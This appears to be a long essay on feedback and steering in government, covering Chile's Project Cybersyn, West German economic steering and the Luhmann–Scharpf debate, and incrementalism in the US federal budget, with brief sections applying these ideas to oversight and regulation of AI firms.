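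Beer added the algedonic signal, named after the Greek words for pain and pleasure, for trouble that a plant cannot fix itself. Just as pain from a burned hand reaches the whole person at once, the signal should reach someone with the authority to act, even if the managers in between would rather that person not hear it. In the Chilean design, an alarm went first to the firm's interventor alone, who had a fixed period to deal with it in any way he chose. If the indicator was still out of range when the period ended, no manager could stop the alarm from going to Corfo's committee for that sector, and from there to Corfo's general management.

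Beer called the choice of these periods "designing freedom", but it also determined how long a problem could go unreported to the levels above. A short period brings in officials in Santiago before local staff have had a chance to fix the problem, while a long one gives it time to grow. The periods also add up. If three levels have four days each, the people at the top hear of the trouble on the twelfth day, which is soon enough for a slowly shrinking stock of dye but far too late for a blocked road.

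### What the team built

Chile had fewer than fifty computers in 1968. The state computer agency owned four large ones and could offer the project time on one of them. For the network, Beer used telex machines, which send typed messages over telephone and radio links. According to Medina's *Project Cybersyn*, the state telecommunications company had 400 of them in storage, which the previous government had bought and never installed. This helped because the country was running out of foreign currency to import more.

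| Part | Purpose | State by September 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| Cybernet, the telex network | Link every nationalised firm to Santiago | In regular use, the only part of which this was true |
| Cyberstride, the statistical filter | Check daily figures and raise alarms | First results in March 1972; alarms did not follow the planned route |
| Operations room | Show officials the state of industry and help them decide | Prototype from December 1972, never in service |
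| CHECO, the economic simulator | Try out policies before adopting them | Experiments only |
| Cyberfolk, meters in people's homes | Carry citizens' approval or displeasure to the government | Unfinished |

The team planned to connect thirty firms by August 1972. In May 1973 Allende told Congress that 26.7 per cent of the nationalised industries, more than a hundred firms with half of the sector's revenue, had joined the system to some degree. He was defending his record, and a firm could count as having joined to some degree if it had a telex machine and an engineer's diagram. Cybersyn probably changed managers' decisions at far fewer firms.

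Medina found that firms sent their figures only once a day, not in real time as Beer's early reports describe, and that the team was frustrated at having to keep reminding them. The first computer assigned to the project fell more than 48 hours behind, so the team moved to a less busy one. From late 1972 Corfo staff compiled a daily report on production, transport and trouble spots, and a messenger took it to the presidential palace. Its data were a few days old, a large improvement on the previous delay of six months. The government kept receiving the reports until September 1973.

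The alarms worked less well. Isaquino Benadof, who led the Chilean programmers, told Medina that his office received the firms' figures each afternoon, ran them through the computer and sent the results to Corfo without first notifying the interventors or waiting for a recovery period to run out. If he remembered correctly, the part of the design that protected the firms' freedom was not used in practice.

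The simulator never got far enough to influence a decision. Ron Anderton, an engineer in England, built most of it with simulation software from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The team tested it on national statistics, got poor results, and blamed the age of the statistics. That may have been right, but a model that leaves out the black market would also give poor results with fresh statistics, and the team never had the data to distinguish between the two explanations.

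The operations room became the best-known image of the project. Seven chairs faced inwards in a circle, surrounded by screens, and their occupants called up data by pressing large buttons. Beer assumed the men who sat there would be unable to type, and he wanted to remove "the girl" who would otherwise sit between them and the machine. He also thought buttons would suit committees of workers. Medina sees in this an assumption that power would stay with men, and that "worker" meant a factory hand, not a typist.

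In March 1972 Beer proposed Cyberfolk, which would have given ordinary citizens an algedonic signal of their own. People in a representative sample of homes would have used a meter to register pleasure or displeasure while a politician spoke on television. Beer hoped that the government would respond to discontent early instead of repressing it later, but he wrote little about how the signals would travel. The meter would have carried very little variety, so a minister could have learned that viewers disliked a speech, but not whether they objected to bread prices or to the minister personally.

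### The strike of October 1972

In October 1972 an association of 40,000 truck owners went on strike to stop the state from creating a competitor. Shopkeepers, bank employees and professional associations joined them, and the strike threatened to bring down the government. Flores set up an emergency centre where members of the Cybersyn team and senior officials used telex messages from all over the country to find out which roads were open and where fuel and raw materials were short. They then sent the available trucks to the places with shortages.

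Beer's account mostly conveys the network's scale and atmosphere. He estimated the traffic at 2,000 messages a day and described the noise of twenty machines clattering at once in Corfo. Medina's evidence comes from several people. Gustavo Silva, who was responsible for energy at Corfo, told her that the network had made it possible to coordinate 200 loyal trucks to counter the effects of the strike. In a letter she found in Beer's papers, Schwember wrote a few weeks after the strike that the team's real influence had grown beyond its wildest fantasy. Flores, who became minister of economics, attributed his appointment to the network's success.

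Medina concludes that the network helped the government survive, but allows that how much it contributed is open to question. That seems a fair reading. Flores and Silva, who had both been on the government's side, spoke to her in 2003, three decades later. Allende also made concessions in response to the strike, including cabinet posts for three senior military officers, so the telex machines were not the only reason he was still in office in November.

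The strike tested much less of Beer's theory than the project's admirers tend to suppose. Officials in the emergency centre read and answered messages without a simulator or an operations room. They needed a fast channel between people who knew where the trucks were and people who could redirect them. A telex network designed without the viable system model might have worked just as well.

After the strike, Beer and Flores drew opposite conclusions. Flores, now responsible for the whole economy, came to think that technology could play only a limited part in saving it. Beer wanted to extend the design from production to distribution, consumption and eventually the whole process of government. The problems of 1973 support Flores's view. In an October 1972 report, Beer wrote that Cybersyn's goal was to bring Chilean industry to full capacity within a year, and its sensors recorded production.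 But the problems were mostly inflation, hoarding, falling copper prices, and a reduction in foreign credit organised by the United States. Corfo could learn within days that a factory lacked spare parts and still have no foreign currency to buy them.

In August 1973 the truck owners struck again. The government used the network as before and could see which roads were open, but could not stop its opponents from attacking the trucks, buses and trains that were still running. By mid-August twenty people had died. On 8 September Allende asked the team to move the operations room to the presidential palace, for reasons Medina could not establish. Three days later the armed forces overthrew him, and he died in the palace. Officers tried and failed to understand the system, then had the room dismantled.

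### Surveillance and participation

Chilean magazines had attacked the project since January 1973. The weekly *Ercilla* ran a story titled "Mr Beer's 'Big Brother'", and the right-wing *Qué Pasa* told its readers that the government was controlling them by computer. Two British magazines, *New Scientist* and *Science for People*, also criticised the system as too centralised. Beer could reply that if the filter passes only exceptions to the centre, and only after the firm's recovery period, the centre knows less about a well-run factory than an ordinary ministry that collects monthly returns.

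This is a good answer as far as the design goes, but it depends on the people who set the ranges and periods, because an official who narrows every range to nothing turns the filter into a complete record. Benadof's recollection also suggests that the firms never had the protection the answer relies on. Beer himself wrote in April 1973 that if a government took the project apart and kept only the tools that suited it, these could become "instruments of oppression". That year the repressive governments of Brazil and South Africa invited him to build similar systems, which he took as proof of the false position he was in.

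Allende made worker participation a condition of the project, and the engineers had instructions to build the factory models with workers' committees. Many engineers instead talked down to the workers or dealt only with management, and most workers never heard of Cybersyn. Tomás Kohn, who modelled textile factories, wrote to Beer in April 1973 that he had not seen a single manager motivated by the project's central idea, and that the project might result in more bureaucracy.

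Beer responded to this failure by insisting that workers should model their own plants, since they knew them best. He also planned training programmes, but the events of 1973 cut them short. At Mademsa, a maker of electrical equipment, employees used the production figures to argue for bonuses. However, work on Cybersyn there depended on a supportive interventor and ended when that manager left.

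### Whose purposes?

In 1981 the Swiss systems theorist Werner Ulrich raised the more basic objection that the viable system model leaves open whose purposes an organisation serves. A well-run prison, for example, has all five of the model's functions. The model includes a policy function but does not determine who may perform it, how others can remove them, or what happens to people who reject the policy.

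Beer had already conceded much of this. He regarded cybernetics as a neutral language that should not develop its own ideology, and he accepted that the same tools could enrich capitalists or strengthen fascists. In Chile, he thought, socialism supplied the purpose. He later became known for the maxim that the purpose of a system is what it does. By that standard, Cybersyn's purpose was to help a besieged government move its supplies, not to give workers control. The maxim is useful for challenging flattering official descriptions, but it doesn't answer Ulrich either, because a system's behaviour doesn't determine who should be able to change it.

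The management scholar Rod Thomas defends Beer, arguing that the critics are imprecise about freedom. Applying a test from political philosophy, he finds that the Chilean leadership was not hostile to political freedom or democracy. He may well be right about Allende, but Ulrich's objection concerns what happens when someone else takes the top position, as the military did in September 1973. The officers abandoned Cybersyn because they could not make sense of it. Nothing in the design would have stopped them from using it if they had taken the time to understand it.

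Defenders of the project often answer the question of purposes with an account of Beer's meeting with Allende in the presidential palace on 12 November 1971. Beer explained the model function by function. When he came to the fifth, which he had reserved for the president, Allende leaned back and said, "At last, the people."

Medina points out that retellings of this scene always rely on Beer's account. She had a 2001 interview with Beer and an interview with Roberto Cañete, the interpreter and the only other person in the room, but she cites only Beer's book for the words themselves. They appeared in the second edition of *Brain of the Firm*, published in 1981, ten years after the meeting. In its preface, Beer wrote that years had passed before he felt able to review his Chilean papers. Allende's remark is plausible because it fits what he said elsewhere about his office, but Beer may have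 improved it in memory.

Even if Allende said exactly this, he was describing an intention. The people could set goals through elections, as they had in 1970, and by occupying factories, as some did against the government's wishes. Cybersyn gave them no new way to do so, because the two that Beer had in mind, the workers' committees and the household meters, never came into use.

### Beer's model and AI in 2026

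Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, use the viable system model, among other ideas, to study how OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other developers arrived at their present products. They observe that a system can be intelligent in a formal sense without being socially or institutionally viable. The model leads to sensible questions about such companies, such as whether the people who watch for long-term risks have any power over the people who ship products, or who can audit a safety report through a channel its writers do not control. But Fletcher and Khan's five research questions are historical and interpretive, and none concerns whether companies that lack one of Beer's functions fare worse.

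The other work, *The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026), is closer to engineering. It proposes a scheme for firms that run AI agents, meaning AI systems that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks. The scheme assigns a different discipline to each scale: control theory to single agents, the theory of complex adaptive systems to groups of interacting agents, cybernetics to teams of people and agents, and the methods of software operations to whole fleets. Beer's ideas belong to the cybernetics of teams. An algedonic channel there would carry a severe warning past dashboards and review boards to the person accountable for the agents. Recursion would give every unit that runs agents its own complete set of controls.

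They also turn Ashby's law into a condition that an auditor could check. The variety of the human overseers, multiplied by the gain from their tools, must at least equal the peak variety of the agents' behaviour. This is the stronger version of the law, which leaves out buffering, so a firm whose agents have access to nothing important could fail the condition and still be safe. To apply it, an auditor would need to count the agents' possible behaviours, which raises the same difficulty that Berrisford saw with large businesses.

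Telukunta and colleagues report three studies of public documents. In the first, 82 per cent of documented failures of working agents involved more than one of their four layers. In the second, none of 22 software tools fully covered the layer of interacting agents. In the third, all 35 public deployments they scored for maturity fell into the lowest band. These results depend on their own categories, but they have published their coding rules so that others can repeat the work. If the scores are right, firms are running agents with weak oversight.

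However, the studies provide little evidence about Beer's theory. All 35 deployments are in the same band, so nobody can check whether well-organised firms have fewer failures than badly organised ones. An algedonic channel also might not have caught the failures that crossed several layers. A direct test would not be hard to design. Telukunta and colleagues already recommend drills in which engineers inject faults. A firm could run the same faults through two similar groups of agents, give only one group an alarm that bypasses the managers, and measure how long a person with authority takes to act in each case.

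## West German economic steering and the dispute over whether society can be steered

While Beer's team was connecting Chile's state-owned factories by telex, the West German government was trying to steer an economy of mostly private firms. Because it could not give those firms orders, it announced targets each year, compared them with the results, and spent or saved public money to close the gap. When this policy ran into trouble in the 1970s, German social scientists began to argue about whether a government can steer the rest of society at all. The sociologist Niklas Luhmann thought it could not, and the political scientist Fritz Scharpf became his main opponent.

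### Four goals and a reserve

West Germany went into its first post-war recession in 1966, and the government fell. In *Konzertierte Aktion*, an article for the trade unions' monthly, Henschel (1967) traced the new coalition under Kurt Georg Kiesinger to the need to close a budget deficit and end the slump at the same time. The coalition's economics minister, Karl Schiller, wanted to leave individual markets alone and steer total demand, an approach he called *Globalsteuerung*.

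The Bundestag, the federal parliament, passed the law for this policy in May 1967, and it came into force in June. The Bundesfinanzministerium's *Act to Promote Economic Stability and Growth* (1967) requires the federal government and the Länder, the states of the federation, to pursue four goals simultaneously within a market economy: stable prices, high employment, external equilibrium (roughly, a balance in payments with other countries), and steady and adequate growth. The Act contains no figures for these goals, so the government chooses the reference values for the variables that Parliament selected. Every January it must present its aims for the year, the measures it plans and its comments on the report of an independent Council of Experts.

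In a boom, the Act also let the government repay debt or pay money into a reserve at the Bundesbank, the central bank. With the consent of the Länder, the government could order them and itself to save up to three per cent of the previous year's tax revenue, and it could cap public borrowing for up to a year. In a slump, it could spend the reserve, borrow up to 5 billion marks beyond the budget and speed up the planning of public works. Extra spending needed the Bundestag's consent, but to limit delay, silence for four weeks counted as consent.

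The government had no such instrument for wages, which unions and employers negotiate without the state. The Act instead provided for talks, known as Concerted Action. Whenever one of the four goals was in danger, the government had to give public authorities, unions and business associations common figures to base their decisions on. The economics ministry had to explain the figures to any participant who asked, but nobody had to follow them. The reasoning was that if a union expects prices to rise by five per cent, it will demand at least that much, and the higher wages help push prices up. If all sides expect two per cent, each can settle for less without losing anything. The Council of Experts had proposed such talks in 1965 as a way to slow inflation without a recession. Unions and employers were willing, but Chancellor Ludwig Erhard refused.

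The economy recovered quickly, and profits soon grew faster than the wages the unions had agreed to. In September 1969 steelworkers and others went on strike without their unions' approval, which made union leaders wary of agreeing to further wage restraint. The talks continued until 1977, when the unions left because the employers had gone to the constitutional court to challenge a law on workers' seats on company boards.

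### Reform planning and the oil shock

Willy Brandt, who became chancellor in 1969, wanted to extend planning from the economy to domestic policy in general. Horst Ehmke, the head of his chancellery, asked the ministries to report their projects to a central register so that the cabinet could plan them together. The ministries saw this as interference, and the register changed little.

Scharpf, who was studying the ministries at the time with the sociologist Renate Mayntz, explained why joint planning is so rare. Departments usually practise what he called negative coordination, in which one department drafts a proposal and the others check only whether it harms their own field. If five departments have four options each, they would have to compare 4⁵, or 1,024, packages to find the best combination. If one department drafts and the other four only check for harm, sixteen checks are enough,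 but nobody considers packages that no single department would have drafted.

In the winter of 1973–74, the price of oil roughly quadrupled. This raised prices generally and led to job losses, because households had less money left for other goods. Demand management could address either problem but not both, since extra spending protects jobs but pushes prices up, and cuts do the reverse. In Ashby's terms, the government had too few responses for the disturbance it faced. The Bundesbank, which did not take orders from the government, kept monetary policy tight to bring inflation down, and by 1975 more than a million people were out of work. Helmut Schmidt had replaced Brandt in 1974, and reform planning gave way to crisis management.

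Mayntz and Scharpf (2005) argue in *Politische Steuerung – Heute?* that the method was already in difficulty when West Germany adopted it. American spending on the Vietnam War was causing inflation that spread to West Germany, and the oil shocks were followed by wild swings in exchange rates and very high dollar interest rates. The 1967 Act provided for external disturbances, but the first response it prescribed was international coordination, which no German government could order.

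### Luhmann's case against steering

Luhmann did not think bad luck with the oil price fully explained these failures. He and Scharpf met on 12 September 1988 at the congress of the German political science association in Darmstadt, and the journal *Politische Vierteljahresschrift* printed both their papers in 1989. Luhmann's paper was republished as *Politische Steuerung* (Luhmann 2020). Scharpf's is in *Auf der Suche nach der Problemlösungsfähigkeit der Politik* (Hepp and Schmidt 2017), a volume of his essays.

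For Luhmann, modern society consists of function systems, among them the economy, law, science and politics. These systems consist of communications rather than people, and each sorts its communications by a code with two values: paying or not paying in the economy, legal or illegal in law, and government or opposition in politics. A communication can connect only to others in the same code. Suppose parliament passes a tax on coal. In politics this is a success for the government and a target for the opposition, while in the economy it is a higher price. A court asks only whether the tax is lawful. The tax doesn't carry the ministers' purpose, such as cleaner air, into the economy or the law.

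Niklas Luhmann concluded that the political system can steer only itself. Its decisions have enormous effects on society, but in his view those effects don't count as steering, and nobody can steer them. Mayntz and Scharpf recall that he compared economic policy to the Hopi rain dance, and the welfare state to an attempt to inflate cows so that they give more milk.

According to *(Ent-)Politisierung als Erklärungsmuster* (Römhildt 2014), a Munich bachelor's thesis on the debate, the Darmstadt paper defines steering as reducing the difference between what is and what ought to be, if possible to zero. A thermostat does this, and so can a labour ministry, by working to close the gap between unemployment and its target. But a car maker hires or dismisses people according to the gap between its sales and its own plan, not the gap the ministry is trying to close.

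Luhmann argued that society as a whole depends on preserving differences and even increasing them, so a process that reduces differences cannot steer it. In markets, for example, people trade only as long as they value things differently. Luhmann therefore thought that whether a society or an economy can be steered was the wrong question, because the answer to it can only be no.

Time adds two difficulties. While a government acts, countless other things happen that it learns of only afterwards. People also notice the attempt to steer them and react to it. If a ministry announces that a subsidy for new houses will end next year, builders rush to start this year, and the housing market soon differs from the one the ministry studied. Steering policy then consists of sending signals, watching what follows and revising the signals. This is still a feedback loop, but a modest one, because the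 government can correct its own signals but cannot count on others ending up where it intended.

### Scharpf's reply

Scharpf began by observing that a good deal of steering works. Oil companies protested against unleaded petrol but then sold it because environmental policy required it. Schools introduced the "new mathematics" after political intervention and later dropped it after further intervention. He admitted that such examples were trivial, but he had picked clear ones because Luhmann never drew a sharp line between steering and mere influence.

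Scharpf's main objection was that Luhmann had left out the actors. Companies and unions can negotiate and keep promises, even though the economy as a whole cannot. Such organisations take part in several function systems at once and have to speak more than one of their languages, which is why companies have legal departments and large research institutes have a commercial director as well as a scientific one. Politicians can guess how currency speculators will react to a decision without speculating themselves. Scharpf granted that such understanding was often poor, and poorer in West Germany than in Sweden, Austria or Japan, but he saw this as a practical difficulty rather than a theoretical impossibility.

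Systems theorists reply that Scharpf observes organisations and then draws conclusions about function systems. A company with an excellent legal department still operates in an economy in which only payments count. That is true, but it matters less than they think, because governments want certain firms to do certain things and rarely try to change the code of the economy.

Scharpf also distinguished a target's steerability from a government's capacity to steer, which Luhmann had conflated. He thought that Luhmann exaggerated the problems of the target and paid too little attention to those of the government. Large organisations need money and legal protection, so they respond when a government changes either. Competition can undermine the result, however. In a later essay, Scharpf gave the example of child labour in the United States. In the early twentieth century, reform-minded states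 wanted to ban it, but the Supreme Court did not let them keep out goods made by children elsewhere. A ban would have hurt their own firms, so each state held back. The federal government could impose a nationwide ban only after the Court changed course in 1937.

On the government's side, Scharpf expected any steering to come from ministries, parties, states and associations rather than from a single actor. Each holds part of the means, and they disagree about the aims, but they can still take one another into account. Whether they do depends on institutions, which Luhmann hardly discussed. Scharpf conceded that governments fail to steer, or do not try, more often than they succeed.

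### Four countries after 1973

His best evidence came from a comparison he published in 1987. Austria, Britain, Sweden and West Germany all had social democratic governments during the crisis of the 1970s, and all four governments wanted full employment. If their results differed, the cause was probably something other than their goals.

The crisis combined inflation with unemployment. Governments and central banks could expand demand or restrict it, and unions could moderate their wage claims or press them. Scharpf analysed this as a game, which in simplified form has four outcomes:

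| | Unions moderate wages | Unions press for high wages |
|---|---|---|
| Demand expands | Full employment, fairly stable prices | Full employment, high inflation |
| Demand shrinks | High unemployment, low inflation | Very high unemployment, inflation falls slowly |

Only the first outcome meets both goals, and no government can reach it alone, because the unions choose the column. Where the central bank is independent, the government does not fully control the row either.

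Austria came closest to keeping both unemployment and inflation low. Its single centralised union federation held wages back, and its central bank worked with the government. Unemployment stayed at about two per cent and inflation was moderate. Sweden kept unemployment equally low with public spending and job programmes, but large wage rises in the mid-1970s led to inflation of around ten per cent and several devaluations.

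In Britain, national union leaders had little control over factory bargaining. They agreed to wage restraint under the Social Contract, which helped bring inflation down from about 24 per cent in 1975, but the agreement collapsed in the strikes of 1978–79. Unemployment had roughly doubled by then. West Germany's unions were moderate enough to allow the first outcome, but the Bundesbank restricted demand. The country had the lowest inflation of the four and the job losses described above.

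The Austrian case refutes the slogan that politics can steer only itself, if the slogan means that governments never achieve their economic aims. Austria's government achieved its aims for several years, and Scharpf can explain how. But Luhmann had not denied that steering has effects. He could say that Austrian union leaders were reducing differences of their own, such as the gap between current and desired membership, in a way that happened to suit the government. Unemployment figures cannot decide between this description and Scharpf's. Römhildt concludes that the two men almost talked past each other, since Luhmann was concerned with whole systems, and Scharpf and Mayntz with particular programmes and the conditions under which they work.

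The two sides did disagree about one question that evidence can settle, which is whether a government can predict how others will respond to its measures. The record is mixed. Mayntz and Scharpf name Austria, Sweden and Germany as the most impressive performers of the 1970s, Japan and Germany for the 1980s, and the United States, Britain, Denmark and the Netherlands for the 1990s. If the list changes every decade, the institutions that explain success in one decade are a poor guide to success in the next. Mayntz and Scharpf accept this. They compare national economic policy to a regatta in which differently equipped boats hold a rough course with unreliable compasses in changing weather, but add that a yacht with a crew can still be steered, unlike a drifting raft.

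They also hold politics responsible for much of the later loss of control. Western governments themselves abolished capital controls and lowered trade barriers, after which investors could leave any country whose taxes or rules they disliked. Economists had persuaded these governments with explicit arguments, for example in a seminar that Oxford economists gave for James Callaghan's Labour cabinet. This is hard to reconcile with Luhmann's theory, in which science can irritate politics but not explain anything to it.

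### Why programmes fail, and what to do instead

Mayntz had coordinated a large research programme on how authorities carry out political programmes, and in 1987 she distinguished four reasons why steering fails. A programme to make landlords insulate their houses could fail for all four reasons.

- Implementation: the building offices lack the staff to check whether landlords comply.
- Motivation: landlords pay for the insulation while tenants save on heating, so landlords have no reason to cooperate.
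- Knowledge: officials do not know which measures save energy in which houses.
- Governability: tenants heat their homes more once it becomes cheaper, and neither orders nor subsidies have much effect on such habits.

Of the four, only governability resembles Luhmann's argument, and Mayntz found it less often than people assumed. When the West German health system resisted reform, she attributed this mainly to organised groups with the power to obstruct it, not to a barrier between the languages of politics and medicine. The distinction matters in practice because a government can hire inspectors or buy off opponents, but it can do nothing about such a barrier.

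The German sociologist Helmut Willke looked for a form of steering that Luhmann's theory would allow, and proposed steering by context. In this approach, the state agrees general conditions with the organisations concerned and leaves each function system to adjust itself to them, rather than dictating results. Concerted Action partly worked this way, since the government supplied figures and the other participants made their own decisions.

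The legal scholar Gunther Teubner proposed reflexive law, which regulates procedures and powers rather than outcomes. Labour law, his usual example, gives unions the right to bargain and strike instead of fixing wages, so that unions and employers have to take each other into account. Teubner thought that law that tries to dictate outcomes tends to fail in one of three ways: the regulated field ignores it, it damages the field, or it takes on so many technical and political tasks that it loses its coherence.

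Legislators need less knowledge to write reflexive law, but someone still has to decide who takes part in the procedure and with what powers. West Germany's labour law worked because unions had members and strike funds. A law that requires a company to examine its own risks, but gives no outsider the power to object, follows Teubner's proposal only in form.

From the 1990s, Mayntz wrote more about governance, the mix of state regulation, negotiated rules and self-regulation through which a society handles its common affairs. Steering theory had started from a government acting on a target, but her research had shown that the conditions for this were seldom present and that the supposed targets often helped write the rules. Governance theory starts from the rules, whoever made them. Mayntz pointed out that both approaches share a bias towards treating politics as an attempt to solve society's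 problems, although politicians also seek power for its own sake. Governance also makes it harder to hold anyone responsible, because the rules have no single author whom voters could remove.

### What the dispute implies for AI firms

No well-known German-language study from 2024 to 2026 sets Luhmann against Scharpf on AI. *Institutionelle Rahmenbedingungen und Lobbystrategien in der KI-Regulierung* (Haentjes 2026) is the nearest in subject. It compares institutions and lobbying in the AI regulation of the European Union and the United States. Its topic is closer to Scharpf, since Luhmann left out actors such as lobbyists and legislatures.

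In Luhmann's view, a company that develops AI would treat a safety law as a cost and a legal risk. It would then try to reduce the difference between its paperwork and what an auditor will accept, which may have little to do with how dangerous its models are. If the law covers only models above a certain size, developers will hear of the threshold before it takes effect, and some will build just below it. A legislator who takes Luhmann seriously can still regulate, but would expect the first version of a rule not to work as intended, and would provide for quick revision and for measurements made outside the company.

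Under Scharpf's theory, the leading developers look like fairly good targets for steering because they are few and large, employ lawyers, and need contracts, permits and investors. Competition between them makes steering difficult, as it did with child labour in the American states. A government that imposes a costly test on its own firms may cause them to lose the market to firms elsewhere, so the rule has to cover the area in which the firms compete. Well-organised firms can also bargain with the state, as AI companies did over the EU's code of practice, and can block rules as well as help write them. Knowledge is likely to be the most serious of Mayntz's four problems, because officials learn much of what they know about a new model from the company that built it.

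The two positions are closer on whether a government can steer the people who use AI. Scharpf agreed with Luhmann that law and money are poor tools for a government that wants to change how families live or how children learn. He thought this was partly because democracies limit the means they use, while totalitarian states have stronger ones. A ministry can therefore expect more success in setting the conditions under which a company releases a chatbot than in changing what pupils do with it at home.

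## The United States federal budget as steering without a central decision

While West German economic policy started from four goals in a statute and a set of figures from the ministry, the United States federal budget of the same years grew out of separate decisions. Dozens of agencies asked for money, committees of Congress cut the requests, and total spending was whatever the results added up to. Charles Lindblom, an economist and political scientist at Yale University, thought a process like this could take more into account than any plan. Like Luhmann, he doubted that anyone could direct a whole society from its centre, but he was more hopeful because he thought people pursuing their own ends often correct one another's mistakes.

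### Small steps and many adjusters

Lindblom (1959), in *The Science of 'Muddling' Through*, begins with an official who has to make policy on inflation. Nobody has the time or knowledge to list every value at stake, such as full employment, reasonable profits and the safety of small savings, decide how much of one is worth how much of another, and then compare all possible policies, including the abolition of prices and markets. Instead, the official aims for level prices, keeps one or two other goals in view, and chooses among a few familiar policies. When the result disappoints, the official tries something slightly different.

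Small steps require less knowledge, because people already know roughly what the present policy does and only have to estimate the effect of the change. Small steps also let people agree on a measure without agreeing on its purpose. In one of Lindblom's examples, liberals in Congress voted to extend old-age insurance because they wanted a stronger welfare state, while conservatives voted for it because they hoped unions would demand less in private pensions.

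An official who looks at so few options and values is bound to miss something important, but Lindblom relied on other people to notice. He argued that every important interest has a watchdog. If a highway department plans a road through a park, the park service will object. Pal's *Assessing incrementalism* quotes his claim that the system can often secure "a more comprehensive regard for the values of the whole society" than any attempt to think of everything in advance. For instance, no part of the American government looked at income distribution as a whole, but farm groups, unions, school boards and tax authorities together shaped it, and a problem that one of them neglected could become another's main concern.

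In *The Intelligence of Democracy* (1965), Lindblom called this process partisan mutual adjustment. "Partisan" means that people pursue their own ends, whether or not they belong to a party. They coordinate without a coordinator, a dominant common purpose, or rules that fully prescribe how they must treat one another. Wikisum's *Lindblom. 1965. The intelligence of democracy*, an anonymous summary, compares this to pedestrians who pass each other on the right although nobody tells them to. Much of the adjustment involves no bargaining. For example, a city that sets its bus fares takes the state's fuel tax as given.

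Incrementalism, the claim that policy moves by small steps, is separate from mutual adjustment. A dictator who raises grain quotas by two per cent a year moves by small steps without adjusting to anyone. Mutual adjustment can also produce a large change. In 1986 the Reagan administration, both parties in Congress and many lobbies negotiated a tax reform that cut the top rate of income tax from 50 to 28 per cent. Lindblom separated the two ideas in "Still Muddling, Not Yet Through", his 1979 reply to his critics. He added that a quick succession of small changes can alter a policy sooner than a large reform that comes once in a generation.

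### Last year's budget plus a little

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky interviewed federal budget officials for *The Politics of the Budgetary Process* (1964) and found that they worked in small steps. They hardly ever reviewed an agency's budget from scratch, but treated last year's sum as the base and argued about the increase. Agencies pressed for more, and the Appropriations Committee of the House of Representatives saw itself as the guardian of the Treasury and cut their requests. Starting from last year's sum saved an enormous amount of work. If each of 56 agencies could have any one of ten budget levels, Congress would have 10⁵⁶ possible budgets to compare.

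In 1966 Wildavsky, Otto Davis and M. A. H. Dempster put the habit into equations. The simplest pair is

x_t = β · y_(t−1) + ξ_t

y_t = α · x_t + η_t

Here x_t is the agency's request for year *t*, after review by the president's Bureau of the Budget, and y_t is the sum that Congress grants. β measures how much more the agency requests than it received last year, and α measures how much of the request Congress approves. ξ and η represent special circumstances that the rules leave out.

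Suppose an agency received $200 million last year, always asks for ten per cent more, and always gets 95 per cent of its request. It asks for $220 million and receives $209 million. The year after, it asks for $229.9 million and receives $218.4 million. Its budget grows by 4.5 per cent a year and doubles in about sixteen years, although nobody has decided that it should.

Davis, Dempster and Wildavsky fitted several such equations to 56 non-defence agencies for the years 1947 to 1963. The simplest pair did best for most agencies, and the correlations were generally above 0.9. In many agencies, however, the coefficients changed abruptly at least once, often around the first budgets of the Eisenhower administration.

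The close fit is less impressive than it looks, because almost any rule predicts the level of a slowly growing budget. If the agency in the example received $215 million instead of the predicted $209 million, the forecast would be off by under three per cent of the total but by 40 per cent of the increase, which was what people had fought over. John Wanat showed in 1974 that figures drawn at random from a plausible range give correlations nearly as high. In 1973 Peter Natchez and Irvin Bupp found that funding for individual programmes at the Atomic Energy Commission rose and fell sharply while its total budget stayed fairly steady.

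The two equations also form a rather odd feedback loop, because the reference value is last year's outcome, so an accident becomes part of the target. Suppose Congress grants the agency only $180 million in one year because of a passing scandal. The next request is $198 million and the next grant is $188.1 million, instead of the $218.4 million it would otherwise have been. The shortfall has grown from $29 million to just over $30 million, and it keeps growing by 4.5 per cent a year, whereas a thermostat would have closed the gap.

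Congress as a whole had no working procedure for choosing total spending until 1974, when it set up budget committees and its own office to forecast revenue and costs. The budget is also slow to respond to new problems, because agencies start work on it about a year and a half before the fiscal year begins. Money for a problem noticed today may be two years away unless Congress passes a special bill.

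Some of the habits Wildavsky described have since weakened. Malachowski, Bookheimer and Lowery (1987), in *The Theory of the Budgetary Process in an Era of Changing Budgetary Roles*, cite research finding that the roles of agencies and committees had changed considerably and that party politics mattered more than the older theory allowed. Lewallen (2024), in *The decline of incrementalism in U.S. lawmaking*, dates a further break to the 1990s, when changes in Congress brought more partisanship into specialised policy areas and made it easier for majority leaders to pass their own agenda.

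### Mostly tiny changes and a few huge ones

The more damaging evidence came from the political scientists Bryan Jones and Frank Baumgartner. With James True, they compiled inflation-adjusted figures for federal budget authority, the legal permission to commit money, in several dozen spending categories from 1947 to 1995. They calculated each category's percentage change in each year and plotted all the changes in one chart.

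If budgets moved only by small steps, with a little random variation, the chart would look like a bell curve. The real chart has a taller, narrower peak close to zero, fewer moderate changes, and long, thick tails of very large ones, a shape statisticians call leptokurtic. If annual changes followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of ten percentage points, a change more than 50 points away from the average would occur about once in 1.7 million cases. In the federal data, changes of that size occur repeatedly. NASA's appropriation, for example, rose from about $960 million in fiscal 1961 to $1.8 billion in 1962 and $3.7 billion in 1963, after a Soviet cosmonaut had orbited the Earth and President Kennedy had promised a moon landing.

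Jones and Baumgartner attribute the shape to scarce attention. Thousands of problems change at once, but Congress and the president can deal seriously with only a few at a time. The rest stay with specialists, who carry on as before. Laws, rival committees and the need for majorities add friction, so warnings pile up until the pressure is great enough to overcome the resistance.

Suppose a problem grows by three units a year. A government that responds in proportion makes an adjustment of three every year. A second government waits until the accumulated problem exceeds ten and then corrects all of it, so it does nothing for three years and makes an adjustment of twelve in the fourth. After twelve years both have made adjustments totaling 36, but the second government's record is nine zeros and three twelves, a crude version of the federal chart. In feedback terms, the second government has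 zero gain for small deviations and suddenly high gain for large ones, with a long delay in between.

The chart alone does not prove this explanation, because it mixes steady categories with volatile ones, and a mixture of several bell curves can have a tall peak and thick tails without any friction. Small categories can also double because of a single project. Jones, Tracy Sulkin and Heather Larsen found better evidence in 2003 by comparing several stages of American politics. The distributions became more extreme from stages where action is easy, such as news coverage, to stages where it is hard, such as budgets. Friction would explain this order better than a mixture of categories, which gives no reason to expect it. In 2009 Jones, Baumgartner and a larger group found the same general shape in the budgets of several other democracies.

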